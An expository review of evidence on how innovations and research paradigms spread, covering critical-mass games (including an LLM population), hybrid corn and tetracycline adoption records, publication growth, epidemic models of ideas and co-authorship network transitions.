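In the Llama 3.1 population, a consensus on Q collapsed without any committed agents. Individual copies had no significant preference between the letters at the start, and a bias toward M appeared only when they reacted to their records of past successes and failures. Llama 3.1 chose M 85 percent of the time after one sequence of two mismatches, but chose Q only 45 percent of the time after the mirror-image sequence.

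Barrie and Törnberg objected that the models might have recognised the game from their training data and reproduced the expected result. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answer in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that models following the textbook strategy would have kept the established letter, so the committed agents should have failed. This is a good answer for the reversals. The percentages are still weak evidence about people, and newer models have replaced all four models tested. But they show how much a critical mass can depend on who is playing and which option is already established, even when the payoffs are the same.

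### Which scientific disputes resemble these games

Players in the naming game can be right only by agreeing with someone, but researchers also care about evidence. In Andreoni's formula, better evidence for a new method raises b, the benefit of adopting it. If b exceeds p, the tipping threshold falls below zero and people switch without waiting for anyone else. A decisive result, such as the bright spot that supported Fresnel's wave theory of light, could raise b above p for much of a field at once. Counting the theory's supporters beforehand would not have shown that a change was coming.

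Scientists also gain from being first. The closest equivalent in the experiments was the reward for early supporters, which went to the four players who had chosen the winning colour for longest. Like credit for a discovery, it went only to those who ended up on the winning side. Andreoni and colleagues found that a group of pioneers formed in every society, but only three of the six societies changed. The reward motivated the people who were already most willing to switch, but not those who were slightly less willing. Rewards for originality might likewise give every new method a few champions but never a majority.

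A committed minority also differs from a share of users. Centola's confederates kept typing "Mary" through repeated failures and lost nothing by it, whereas a researcher whose papers failed that often might lose her funding. If 25 percent of a field's researchers have used a new method, many of them may only be trying it out. They might return to the old method, just as all the converts in Centola's unsuccessful groups went back to the old name.

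The games are a much better guide to disputes over shared standards and tools, such as units of measurement, gene names, file formats and common test data. Much of the value of these comes from other people making the same choice. Suppose a new file format would save a laboratory 20 hours a year, but exchanging files would take it an extra 100 hours if everyone else used the old format. If each mismatch adds the same amount of time, the tipping threshold is 0.5 − 0.5 × 20/100, or 40 percent. A converter that cut the 100 hours to 25 would lower the threshold to 10 percent, so forecasters should watch for converters as well as count users.

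Even for tools, inferior choices don't always persist. The 2017 draft by Andreoni and colleagues cites three experiments in which groups chose between technology platforms that were more valuable when more people used them. The groups coordinated on the better platform, even after the experimenters forced them to start on the worse one. Andreoni and colleagues attribute the failures in their own game to the extra cost of going first, so a forecaster needs to find out whether early users of a new tool face a similar disadvantage.

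Most changes of research paradigm involve both evidence and coordination. Evidence can show whether a new method makes better predictions, but whether referees will accept a paper that uses only that method depends partly on what other people in the field do. Referees who insist on the traditional analysis penalize researchers for standing out, and the behavior of the players who set their own penalties gives some reason to doubt that a field will lower this penalty voluntarily.

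The baseline societies suggest that a record of use can be misleading in such a field. By the last rounds, more than 90 percent of players were expected to prefer green, yet none of the six societies had adopted it, and an adoption curve would have looked flat throughout. To detect a similar situation in science, someone could ask researchers which method they would use if their colleagues did too, and what share of colleagues would be enough, as the survey on affirmative action did. Publishing the answers might set off the change, as the poll seems to have done in five societies out of six.

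## Adoption records of technologies

The adoption records of farmers, doctors and firms are a better test than laboratory games of whether real adoption follows the models. These adopters take years to decide and risk much more than the few cents a player risks on each choice. The most studied record is of hybrid corn, which is grown from seed that breeders produce by crossing inbred lines. It yielded about 15 to 20 percent more than ordinary corn, and American farmers began planting it on a large scale in the 1930s.

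### Two communities in Iowa

Ryan and Gross report in *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities* that hybrid corn seed left the experimental stage in about 1927 and was in practically universal use among Iowa farmers a little over ten years later. Some farmers adopted it ten years or more before others. Gross interviewed the farmers in Scranton and Grand Junction, according to Iowa State University's *Changing How We Understand Change*. Most farmers first heard of the seed from salesmen, but their neighbours persuaded them to try it. The adoption dates rely on the farmers' memories of a period stretching back more than a decade.

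Rogers reports that about 10 percent of the 259 farmers in the analysis had adopted by 1933 and 40 percent by 1936, and that all but two had by 1941.

Young used this study to illustrate his tests in the 2009 version of his paper on diffusion. His test for contagion is easy to run on Rogers's three figures. If p is the share of adopters, Young proved that under contagion the quantity

(dp/dt) / [p(1 − p)]

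must fall over time, however much people differ in susceptibility. (In a population of identical people who only copy one another, it stays constant, and the curve is logistic.) This quantity is the speed at which ln[p/(1 − p)], the log-odds of adoption, is rising. So the log-odds should climb more and more slowly.

| Year | Adopters | Log-odds | Average rise per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
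| 1933 | 10% | −2.20 | – |
| 1936 | 40% | −0.41 | 0.60 |
| 1941 | 99.2% | 4.86 | 1.05 |

The log-odds of adoption climbed faster after 1936, which contagion alone cannot explain. At 0.60 a year, the most that contagion would allow, adoption would have reached 93 percent by 1941 and left about 18 holdouts, but there were only two. Rounding doesn't explain the difference, because even with 8 percent in 1933 and 42 percent in 1936, contagion would have left about ten.

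The result favours social influence or learning but doesn't distinguish between them, because adoption driven by learning from one harvest a year can also accelerate from the start.

The conclusion against contagion is less certain than the arithmetic, because the test assumes that farmers' susceptibility stayed constant, and conditions changed during those years. Seed was so scarce in the early 1930s that most farmers could not have planted hybrids even if they had wanted to, although Ryan thought the shortage seldom held anyone back. Breeders also kept releasing better varieties.

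The weather may have mattered more. Sutch (2008), in *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests, and the Adoption*, argues that hybrid corn had no unambiguous economic advantage in 1936. He credits the early adoptions to a propaganda campaign by the Department of Agriculture under its secretary, Henry Wallace, who had founded Pioneer Hi-Bred, the most prominent hybrid seed company, and still had a financial interest in it. He argues that later adopters were responding to the droughts of 1934 and 1936. If so, an outside shock caused at least part of the acceleration that looks like social influence. Drought can't fully explain the S-curve, though, because adoption in southern states also followed one in the 1940s. Comparing Iowa districts that had severe drought with those that had mild drought would be a better test than examining the shape of the total adoption curve.

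### Logistic curves for 31 states

In his dissertation, Griliches fitted logistic curves to the share of corn acreage planted with hybrid seed in 31 states and 132 smaller districts. He dated the start of each curve to the year it passed 10 percent of its ceiling. The durations below follow from his slopes.

| State | Start | Years from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
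| Iowa | 1936 | 4.3 | 100% |
| Illinois | 1936 | 5.6 | 100% |
| Kansas | 1940 | 9.8 | 94% |
| Tennessee | 1943 | 12.9 | 80% |
| Texas | 1944 | 8.0 | 78% |
| Georgia | 1948 | 8.8 | 80% |

The curves fit the data very well. Iowa's curve gives 5 percent for 1935 and 90 percent for 1940, and the actual figures were 6 and 90 percent. Across the states, the curves accounted for between 89 and 99 percent of the variation in the log-odds.

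Griliches advised taking these percentages "with a grain of salt". He had chosen each ceiling by eye, trying different values until the points fell on a nearly straight line, which is bound to make the fit look better. He had also discarded the data below 5 percent and above 95 percent of the ceiling, where small errors make a large difference. That is sensible for summarising a curve, but it removes much of the early record that Young's tests need. He also noted that an S is the simplest path for anything that has to get from 0 to 100 percent, so finding one is not surprising.

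The ceilings were less certain than the table suggests. The dissertation put them at 60 percent for Mississippi and 53 percent for Louisiana. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) projected that the South as a whole would reach 70 to 80 percent.

### What profit explained

Southern farmers look slow to adopt hybrid corn in these records partly because good hybrids for the South appeared only in the mid-1940s. Breeders had to develop hybrids separately for each region's climate and pests, and seed companies went first to places where corn was densely planted and a salesman could reach many buyers. The rank correlation between the density of corn and the date of entry was about 0.7, or 0.9 without the Southeast. A new research method may likewise arrive late in a field because nobody has adapted it to that field's problems, and a forecaster who counts only users would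 mistake this delay for resistance.

Once hybrid corn seed was available, it spread faster where farmers stood to gain more from it. Two measures of the potential gain, corn acreage per farm and the usual yield before hybrids, accounted for about two thirds of the variation in speed between states. Griliches also tried to explain year-to-year changes within areas from corn prices, seed prices and the hybrids' recent advantage, but these variables explained nothing significant beyond the upward trend.

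Profit is also hard to separate from everything else about a place. Griliches found that living standards had no significant effect on the speed of adoption, but he conceded that poor people and poor corn tended to occur in the same places. His best counterexample was the western edge of the Corn Belt, where adoption was slow even though farmers were not especially poor.

*Technology Adoption*, a later economics paper, reopened the argument by comparing hybrid corn with tractors, computers and treatments for heart attacks. Some states consistently adopted effective technologies early. These states tended to have more social capital (roughly, trust and civic ties) and more high school graduates in 1928, whereas income per head was not closely associated with adoption. This counts against the view that social differences cancel out, since the profitability of corn can't explain how quickly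 a state's doctors prescribe a heart drug. But it doesn't show that people in those states copied one another, because better-educated people might have judged the evidence sooner on their own.

### Doctors and tetracycline

The best-known evidence of contagion comes from medicine. *The Diffusion of an Innovation Among Physicians* (Coleman, Katz and Menzel, 1957) examined how 125 doctors in four Illinois cities took up a new antibiotic, tetracycline. The researchers asked the doctors which colleagues they turned to for advice, discussion and friendship. They dated each doctor's first use of the drug from pharmacies' prescription records instead of relying on memory, as Ryan and Gross had.

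Doctors with many ties to colleagues adopted earlier, and their adoption snowballed. Isolated doctors adopted at a steadier rate, as if each were responding alone to outside information. This difference resembles the Bass model's distinction between imitation and constant outside influence.

Researchers then disagreed about who was influencing whom. Burt (1987), in *Social Contagion and Innovation*, distinguished influence through contact, communication and competition. A doctor can learn about a drug by seeing a colleague use it, but may also adopt it to keep up with a rival he never talks to. Burt's reanalysis favoured competition as the explanation, because doctors followed others in similar network positions more than the colleagues they talked to.

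In *Medical Innovation Revisited*, Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001) questioned whether there had been any contagion in the spread of tetracycline. Drug companies had marketed it aggressively, and none of the earlier analyses had allowed for this. When Van den Bulte and Lilien added newly collected advertising data, the effect of contagion disappeared.

The effect of advertising could be confused with the influence of colleagues. Suppose advertising persuades 2 percent of the remaining doctors in one month, 4 percent in the next and 8 percent in the third. The number of previous adopters also rises each month, so an analysis without the advertising figures would attribute the whole increase to colleagues.

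The reanalysis is a strong reason not to cite tetracycline as proof of contagion, but it is weaker evidence that doctors ignore their colleagues. The sample was small, and tetracycline closely resembled antibiotics the doctors already prescribed, so they had little to learn from each other about it. Researchers have much more to learn from colleagues about an unfamiliar method.

### What counts as use

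Hybrid corn has at least three adoption curves: the share of farmers who had tried it, the share of acreage planted with it, and the share of farmers who had converted completely. Almost no farmer planted all his corn with hybrid seed the first time he tried it, so the first curve ran ahead of the second, and the third ran behind. Counting trials would have dated the change years earlier than counting complete conversions.

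Surveys of generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request, show how much measured adoption depends on the question asked. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming) surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64 in late 2024. Nearly 40 percent used generative AI. Among workers, 23 percent had used it for work in the previous week, and 9 percent used it every working day. If a survey had switched from asking workers about weekly use at work to asking everyone about any use, measured adoption would have risen by about 17 points without anybody changing their behaviour.

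Counting firms gives a different picture of adoption. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney et al., 2024) used a US Census Bureau survey that asked businesses whether they had used any kind of AI to produce goods or services in the past two weeks. The share that said yes rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to 5.4 percent in February 2024. The survey counts each firm once, whether it has five employees or 50,000, and a manager may not know that staff are using a chatbot. The equivalent problem in research is whether to count laboratories, scientists or papers.

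In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006) assembled records of about 115 technologies in more than 150 countries over 200 years. They found that technologies do not spread along a logistic curve once the measure includes how intensively people use them. For example, the number of telephone calls can keep growing after every household has a telephone. Hybrid corn is a favourable case for the logistic curve because its adoption is measured as a share of acreage, which cannot exceed 100 percent.

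### Take-off, and the products that never did

Golder and Tellis (1997), in *Will It Ever Fly?*, studied when sales of new household products such as appliances suddenly take off. For 16 kinds of product launched after the Second World War, sales took off six years after launch on average, when 1.7 percent of the potential market had bought the product and its price had fallen to 63 percent of the original.

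A share of 1.7 percent is far below the critical masses of 10 to 43 percent in the synthesis by Everall and colleagues, so a sudden rise in sales does not necessarily mean that a product has reached critical mass. The fall in price is an obvious alternative explanation.

An average delay of six years is also of little use for judging a product that has not taken off yet, because the average leaves out products that never do. Suppose companies launch 40 products, of which 16 eventually take off, half of them within six years. After six years, 32 products have not taken off, and only eight of them, or one in four, ever will. Someone who studied only the 16 successes would expect all 32 to take off soon.

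The hybrid corn studies have the same bias. Ryan and Gross chose an innovation that nearly every farmer in the two communities had already adopted, and Griliches left out districts that grew very little corn. Neither study can show how often a promising seed reaches 5 percent of farmers and then stops spreading.

### Looking for jumps and thresholds

None of Griliches's fitted curves jumps. The steepest of the 132 district curves, from Minnesota, takes about 3.2 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its ceiling and never rises by more than a third of the acreage in one season. In the magnet model, strong imitation just below the critical strength would produce a curve like this, but so would a steady fall in costs.

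Jumps could still have happened on a smaller scale. Missouri as a whole took 7.7 years to go from 10 to 90 percent, but its three northern districts took less than four. Griliches noticed that combining unlike areas generally made the curve flatter. If the many villages in a district had each tipped in a single spring, but in different years, the district's curve would still be smooth. Farmers who converted a few acres at a time would have smoothed it further.

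An adoption date also doesn't reveal a person's threshold. A farmer who adopts when 30 percent of his neighbours have done so may have been waiting for 30 percent, for 12 percent and a good harvest, or for cheaper seed. To narrow down the explanations, a researcher needs to know what each person stood to gain. If people decide independently, those with more to gain should adopt first. Suppose that farmers with 50 acres of corn adopt early in a village of enthusiasts, while farmers with 100 acres of equally good corn hold out for years in a village of sceptics. Differences in profit can't explain that reversal, although better information in the first village could. Researchers could compare research departments in the same way, provided somebody records what the method would have been worth to the people who did not use it.

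## Publication and co-authorship records of scientific fields

Researchers have recorded when individual farmers and doctors took up innovations, but few people have done this for scientists taking up a new method. Nearly every paper has a date and a list of authors, though, so the growth of fields and who works with whom are well documented. These records show the adoption of a research paradigm only if somebody has checked what the authors did.

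### The whole literature

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price described the growth of science as exponential. In 1963 he argued that this could not last and that the exponential would bend into an S-curve. The foreword to a later edition of his book, *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, treats the eventual saturation as inevitable. Price suspected that saturation had already begun, writing that perhaps growth "has slowed down and is about to stop" (quoted by Pendlebury in *Science's Go-Go Growth*).

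The scientific literature has kept growing since Price wrote in 1963. Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020), in *Growth rates of modern science*, combined four publication databases and found that the total number of papers had grown by 5.08 percent a year since 1952, doubling every 14 years. At that rate, the literature became about 15 times as large between 1963 and 2018. Price thought that science could not grow by another factor of a hundred. He may still be right, because a hundredfold increase from 1963 would take until about 2056 at the same rate.

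Growth averaged 2.87 percent a year until about 1809, then 5.62 percent until 1881 and 3.78 percent until 1952. A model with several exponential phases fitted far better than a single exponential or logistic curve. Of the two single curves, the exponential fitted better for all publications and for the life sciences, while the logistic fitted slightly better for the physical and technical sciences.

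It is odd that the single logistic curve fit much worse than the single exponential, because a logistic curve with a very high ceiling is practically an exponential. Bornmann and colleagues count six parameters in each model, but the logistic needs an extra one for its ceiling, so it presumably had less freedom elsewhere. They did not test a series of S-curves, which they considered implausible. The steady growth since 1952 is better evidence against Price's forecast than the logistic curve's poor fit.

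The phases identified depend on the data. In an earlier paper, Bornmann and Mutz (2014) had found three phases, with the growth rate roughly tripling each time and no slowdown after 1881. Only one of the four databases in the later study goes back before 1805, and statistical estimates fill the gaps in the others. The literature in the technical sciences apparently grew by 22.78 percent a year from 1793 to 1810, which would have made it more than 30 times as large in 17 years. Bornmann and colleagues do not explain this growth, but a change in what the databases cover seems more likely than so large an increase in research during the Napoleonic Wars.

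Their fits explain more than 99 percent of the variation, but they use running totals, which are always smooth. If every scientist stopped publishing for a year, a total that had been growing by 5 percent a year would stay level.

The total number of publications across all of science also can't show one paradigm replacing another. Bornmann and colleagues attribute most of the growth in publications to an increase in the number of researchers, citing a study of more than 40,000 scientists whose individual output, adjusted for co-authorship, had not risen. The literature could keep growing by 5 percent a year whether all of its fields changed their methods or none did.

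### Ideas as infections

In *The power of a good idea*, Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues (2005) tracked the spread of a single method, Feynman diagrams, which are drawings that physicists use to organise long calculations about interacting particles. Richard Feynman and Freeman Dyson introduced the diagrams in the United States in the late 1940s. Bettencourt and colleagues counted the authors who used or discussed them in the main physics journals of the United States and Japan from 1949 to 1954, and of the Soviet Union from 1952 to 1959. They had to search the journals page by page, because many authors cited Feynman or Dyson without using the diagrams, and others used the diagrams without citing either man.

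Bettencourt and colleagues then fitted models of infectious disease to the three curves. In the simplest model, the number of adopters, I, changes at the rate

dI/dt = βSI/N − (γ + μ)I

where S is the number of people who could still adopt, N is the size of the community, β is the rate at which contact produces converts, and γ + μ is the rate at which adopters lose interest or leave. The first term is ordinary contagion, as in the logistic equation. Unlike the logistic model, this one has newcomers joining the community every year. A second model adds an incubation period, when people are learning the method but have not yet published with it. A third also adds sceptics, who persuade others to reject it. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau was one, and told a student that it would be "immoral" to chase such fashions.

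The main result is the reproductive number, the average number of converts that one adopter eventually makes in a community where nobody else has adopted. The best fits were:

| | Simplest model | With incubation | With incubation and sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities fitted per country | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Average error per data point, US | 2.8 authors | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Potential adopters at the start, US | 114 | 479 | 99 |
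| Eventual size of the community, US | 1,100 | 1,800 | 2,000 |
| Reproductive number, US | 12 | 38 | 18 |
| Reproductive number, Japan | 50 | 150 | 75 |
| Reproductive number, Soviet Union | 6 | 53 | 19 |

The eventual size follows from the fitted rates at which people join and leave. All three models fit the American data to within three authors on average, but their estimates of how many people could have adopted at the start differ by a factor of almost five. None of the national curves had begun to level off, so the data contain little information about a ceiling. The six years of American and Japanese data also couldn't show whether adopters or sceptics would prevail, because Bettencourt and colleagues got equally good fits either way. For the published results, they allowed only solutions in which adopters prevail.

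The large reproductive numbers come mainly from the assumption that people keep using the diagrams for a long time. In two of the American fits, the rate of leaving was 0.025 a year, the lowest value that Bettencourt and colleagues allowed. If they had allowed half that value and the other estimates had stayed the same, the 38 in the table would have roughly doubled.

The ranking is more reliable than the numbers, since Japan comes first in every model. The historical record suggests a reason: Japanese physicists had just founded a national group for particle theory, with its own newsletter, and new universities were spreading young researchers around the country. Contagion is also much better documented here than in the case of tetracycline. Nearly every adopter is known to have had repeated contact with other users first, and more than 80 percent of the early adopters were graduate students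 or postdocs. Older physicists mostly did not retrain. But this evidence comes from letters, lecture notes and interviews, and could not have been inferred from the curves alone.

### Crossing from one discipline to another

In *Can epidemic models describe the diffusion of topics across disciplines?*, Kiss, Broom and colleagues (2009) treated disciplines as the units that an idea infects. Their example was kinesin, a protein that moves along fibres inside cells. Biologists reported its discovery in 1985, and by 2007 the database contained 4,021 papers on it. Kiss and colleagues divided science into 171 subject categories and counted a category as active from its first kinesin paper.

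In the simplest model, the yearly rate at which a discipline becomes active, meaning that it takes up kinesin, is τ times the share of its citations that go to disciplines already active. The best value of τ was 0.174, so a discipline with half of its citations going to active disciplines would have about an 8 percent chance of becoming active in the next year. A second version ignores the real pattern of citations and makes all links equal, and a third adds an incubation period.

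| Model | Quantities fitted | Incubation period | Largest error in the number of active categories | Misfit for individual categories (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation links | 1 | None | 8.9 | 1,396 |
| Equal links | 1 | None | 19.6 | 1,701 |
| Incubation, fitted to the total | 2 | 15.5 years | 4.5 | 1,461 |
| Incubation, fitted to individual categories | 2 | 4 years | 14.9 | 1,359 |

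Using the real citation links cut the largest error by more than half without adding a parameter, which is good evidence that kinesin research spread along existing connections between disciplines. (The citations date from 2006, however, so some of the links may have grown up during the period the model was supposed to explain.)

The evidence on incubation is much weaker. Kiss and colleagues conclude that periods of 4 to 15.5 years support the view that topics have trouble crossing disciplinary boundaries. Each figure is an estimate for all disciplines, not for the fastest or slowest. The 15.5-year estimate best matches the total number of active categories, and the 4-year estimate best matches which categories were active. Each does worse than the simplest model on the other measure. A longer incubation period also has much the same effect on the curve as a lower τ, so raising both still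 gives a fairly good fit. Neither number is therefore a reliable guide to how long chemists, for example, will take to pick up a method from biology.

### The rise and fall of fields

In *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields*, Singh, Barme and colleagues (2022) studied 1,456,403 papers from arXiv, an online archive where scientists post papers and label them with subject tags. They treated each of 175 tags as a field. Because the archive doubled in size every six years, they measured each field's share of the year's papers instead of its number of papers.

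They fitted a Gumbel curve, a lopsided hump that rises quickly and falls slowly:

G = (1/β) e^(−z) e^(−e^(−z)), where z = (t − α)/β

Here t is the time since the field's first paper, α is the date of the peak and β sets the width. This β is not the contact rate in the epidemic models. When β is four years, a field's share takes 3.9 years to rise from half its peak to the peak, and 5.8 years to fall back to half.

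If the archive stayed the same size, the running total of the field's papers would follow a Gumbel curve, an S-curve that is steepest when 37 percent of the papers have appeared, rather than 50 percent as in a logistic curve. Someone who assumed a logistic curve at the peak would expect as many papers still to come as had already appeared, while the Gumbel curve implies 1.7 times as many.

Singh and colleagues tested the curve only on fields with at least ten years of activity and a single peak at least three years from either end of the collection period. Of the 175 fields, 72 qualified, and the curve fitted 66 of them. That is 92 percent of the fields tested but only 38 percent of the original set.

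The second condition matters most for anyone looking for jumps. It excludes a field whose share jumps from 1 percent to 5, falls to 2 when the first results disappoint, and then jumps to 6, because that field has two peaks. The third condition removes fields that were still rising when the data ended in 2018, including any that had just taken off. A field with one sudden jump and a slow decline could still qualify, but the test of fit was lenient, allowing a gap of almost 0.3 between the observed and fitted distributions. The study shows that many fields with one peak have humps of roughly similar shape, but it can't show that fields rarely jump, because the selection removed many of the fields where jumps would appear.

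A field's share can also fall without the field declining. If its share halves in six years while the archive doubles, the field publishes as many papers as before. Physicists used the archive first and computer scientists joined later in large numbers, so many physics fields would have lost share even if physics had been thriving. A change of method within a field, such as the switch from recurrent neural networks to Transformers in language processing, would not show up if papers of both kinds had the same tag.

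Singh and colleagues found that papers from a field's earliest stage had the highest disruption index, a score for whether later papers cite a work instead of the earlier work it built on. They calculated it as

(citing only the paper − citing the paper and its references) / (all papers citing either)

The calculation used only citations within the archive. An early paper's references were often too old to be in the archive, and a paper with no references there got a disruption score of 1 as soon as it was cited. Early papers may therefore look disruptive because the archive was young. The same problem affects the finding that authors in the earliest stage were on average 8 percent of the way through their list of papers, since the list could not begin before the archive did.

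### A giant cluster of co-authors

Co-authorship records show how scientists work together, which paper counts and shares leave out. In *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks*, Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur (2009) built networks that linked scientists who had written a paper together. As the fields they studied developed, small separate groups joined into one large cluster. In *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition*, Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015) compared nine fields and argued that all had gone through the same kind of phase transition, similar to percolation.

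Their argument starts with how the number of links, E, grows with the number of authors, N:

E = cN^α

where c and α are constants for each field. (This α is an exponent, not the date of a peak.) The average number of links per author is 2E/N, because each link belongs to two people, so it grows as N^(α − 1). If α is 1, it stays constant as the field grows. In nanotechnology α was 1.36, so a tenfold increase in authors meant 2.3 times as many links for each. According to the formula, the average nanotechnologist had about 2 co-authors when the field had 1,460 authors and about 14 when it had 334,000.

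Once people have enough links, a giant cluster forms. The mathematics is simplest in a network whose links are random. A person is outside the giant cluster only if none of their links leads to it, so with an average of k links each, the share of people inside it, u, satisfies

u = 1 − e^(−ku)

If k, the average number of links per person, is 1 or less, the giant cluster's share of the population is zero. The share is 18 percent when k is 1.1, 58 percent when k is 1.5, and 80 percent when k is 2. It rises steeply but continuously as k increases.

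In the nine fields, the transition came at very different sizes:

| Field | Exponent α | Authors at the transition | Links per author at the transition | Authors by the end of the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H5N1 influenza | 1.05 | 18 | 3.7 | 66,629 |
| Scrapie and prions | 1.12 | 61 | 2.0 | 14,620 |
| Cosmological inflation | 1.38 | 114 | 1.7 | 3,410 |
| Carbon nanotubes | 1.17 | 157 | 4.0 | 4,190 |
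| Quantum computing | 1.22 | 171 | 2.9 | 7,518 |
| Cosmic strings | 1.21 | 228 | 2.2 | 2,292 |
| String theory | 1.36 | 915 | 2.0 | 25,022 |
| Nanotechnology | 1.36 | 1,460 | 3.7 | 333,990 |
| Sustainability science | 1.27 | 6,285 | 3.1 | 36,984 |

Bettencourt and Kaiser say that the fields nevertheless show universality near the transition. Their order parameter is the share of authors in the largest cluster. Just past the transition, it grows in proportion to

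(k/k_c − 1)^0.5

where k_c is the number of links per author at the transition. A field four times as far past the transition therefore has twice the share. In a random network the exponent is 1, so the result, if it holds, says more than that a giant cluster formed. Together with two other exponents, it suggests that a young field looks like beads on a string, with close-knit groups of co-authors joined in a chain by a few people who work with both neighbours.

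### How far the comparison with percolation holds

Bettencourt and Kaiser acknowledge that most of the fields show "only limited and noisy scaling" near the transition. They use nine points, one per field, to test how the share of authors in the largest cluster depends on the field's size, and the 95 percent range for the exponent runs from 0.22 to 0.69. For influenza, their fitted line puts about a third of the 18 authors, or six people, in the largest cluster, and a single paper with six authors would be enough to create a cluster that size.

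Large teams also distort bigger networks, because each author of a paper is linked to all the others. *Scale-free identity* (2024), a study of research on social networks, reports that papers with up to 84 authors hid the underlying pattern. It also found three areas, including economic sociology and web science, where links per author were rising but no giant cluster had formed. According to the study, one will inevitably form if the rise continues, but this does not establish when.

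Giant clusters also form outside single research fields. *Growth and structure of Slovenia's scientific collaboration network* (2010) found one among all of the country's scientists, who share no paradigm. It contained more than 70 percent of them throughout the period from 1985 to 2010. *Who is the best connected scientist?* found that giant clusters made up 80 to 90 percent of most of the databases it examined, and noted that in random networks they form by a continuous transition.

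The transition can also happen without anyone new adopting the method. Suppose a field has two separate co-authorship clusters of 50 authors each, all using the same method. If an author from one cluster writes a paper with an author from the other, the largest cluster doubles from 50 authors to 100. The number of people using the method is still 100, so an adoption curve would stay flat, even though the merger is a real change in how the field can exchange ideas.

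Bettencourt and Kaiser object to counts over time because they miss the change in a field's structure. The number of new authors per year grew roughly exponentially in nanotechnology and even faster in sustainability science, but neither curve shows when the giant cluster of co-authors formed. The same plot of co-authorship links against authors describes both fields very well, which is a good reason to look at networks as well as counts. But if the transition can't be seen in the growth curve, it may not help much in forecasting growth either. By the end of the record, sustainability science had six times as many authors as at its transition, cosmic strings had ten times as many, and influenza had 3,700 times as many.

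The starting date of the records can create an apparent transition. In *Evolution of the social network of scientific collaborations*, Barabási, Jeong and colleagues saw a giant cluster grow in mathematics and neuroscience between 1991 and 1998, but they denied that this was percolation. They argued that nearly all authors in most fields belong to one cluster from very early on, and that it seemed to grow only because the database began in 1991 and omitted earlier collaborations. Bettencourt and Kaiser tried to follow fields from their beginnings, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Two chemists who had worked together for years would still appear unconnected until they wrote a paper that matched the search terms for nanotechnology.

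### Fields that nobody picked by hand

Bettencourt and Kaiser chose nine fields that they already knew had become established. Citron and Way (2018) tried to avoid this kind of selection in *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity*. They used a computer to sort 189,000 papers on condensed matter physics, the study of solids and liquids, into 50 topics based on the wording of their titles and abstracts, without information about who wrote them.

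In 22 of the 50 topics in Citron and Way's main data, the co-authors formed separate groups, then a loose, treelike cluster, then a dense one. Another 17 had reached only the treelike stage, nine showed little or no sign of a giant cluster, and the paper does not account for the other two. Ten experimental topics did form a large cluster in a second database, which covered experiments better. Citron and Way conclude that a "large majority" of topics go through the transition, but fewer than half did in their main data, and a few of the topics were probably not coherent subjects.

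They also drew papers at random from the same condensed matter collection, regardless of topic, and found that the people who wrote them did not form the same kind of cluster. This shows that the topics correspond to real communities, but it is a weak test of anything more, since people who work on different topics are less likely to write papers together. A stronger test would keep each topic's papers and team sizes but shuffle which authors wrote which papers. If a dense cluster still formed at about the same time, ordinary growth in the number and size of teams would be enough to explain it.

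Citron and Way's most important test was to delete co-authorship links that went unrenewed for two or five years. Earlier studies had kept every link forever, so two people who wrote one paper together in 1993 still counted as collaborators in 2015. With old links deleted, giant clusters often formed much more slowly or not at all, and one began to break up again. Quantum computing and research on magnetic materials still had giant clusters when links lasted five years. In fields like these, the cluster represents people who are still working together, but in others it may mostly reflect past collaborations, much as a curve of everyone who has ever tried a method includes those who gave it up.

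### Cold fusion

In 1989 two chemists announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. Many papers followed, but other laboratories failed to confirm the result, and most researchers left the topic. *Failed information epidemics* (Ackermann, 2006) discusses this case and polywater, a supposed new form of water that also attracted a rush of papers before the finding was discredited. In both cases, a growth curve fitted to the first papers would have looked like that of a successful new field.

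Cold fusion was the only field in the 2009 study whose co-authorship network had an exponent α consistent with 1, meaning that its authors did not gain more collaborators as the field grew. Bettencourt and Kaiser take a giant cluster in such a network as a sign that researchers have come to share questions, concepts and methods, and on that reading cold fusion researchers never did.

This is only one case. If the pattern held for other failures, it would be useful, because the number of links per author is easy to calculate while a field is still young. But the exponent describes the field's whole history, including the years after most people had left, so the sparse network may be a result of the failure to replicate rather than an early sign of it. The margin is also small. Influenza research had an exponent of 1.05 and became a large field, and the 2015 paper gives no error ranges for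 the exponents of individual fields.

A fair test would start with every new topic that appeared in a given year, including those since forgotten. Researchers could measure links per author when each topic reached 100 authors, using only the papers published by then, and check which topics had survived ten years later. They would also need to compare the result with a forecast based on the number of papers alone, since a network measure is useful only if it predicts survival better than that forecast.

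## Records of one research paradigm replacing another

A new field can grow without any other field shrinking, but for one paradigm to replace another, the old one has to lose followers. Either they change their minds, or they leave and newcomers choose the new paradigm. Planck, whom Kuhn quoted, thought that scientists seldom changed their minds and that a new truth is accepted as its opponents die. The economist Paul Samuelson's shorter version, that science progresses one funeral at a time, is better known.

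Planck's principle implies a limit on how fast a new paradigm can spread. Suppose a field stays the same size, careers last 35 years, nobody converts and every newcomer joins the new paradigm. If career ages are evenly spread, one thirty-fifth of the original members retire each year, so the new paradigm takes 28 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of the field. If the field grows by 10 percent a year, the same rise takes about 16 years, because newcomers soon outnumber the original members. If a new paradigm spreads faster than this, established researchers must be converting or leaving early.

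### Age and the acceptance of new theories

Physicists accepted Planck's own work on heat sooner than his principle suggests. Messeri (1988), in *Age Differences in the Reception of New Scientific Theories*, points out that Planck's thesis was generally accepted little more than ten years after he first failed to interest physicists in it. Wilhelm Ostwald, a leading opponent, was only five years older than Planck, while Ludwig Boltzmann, who helped persuade physicists, was 14 years older.

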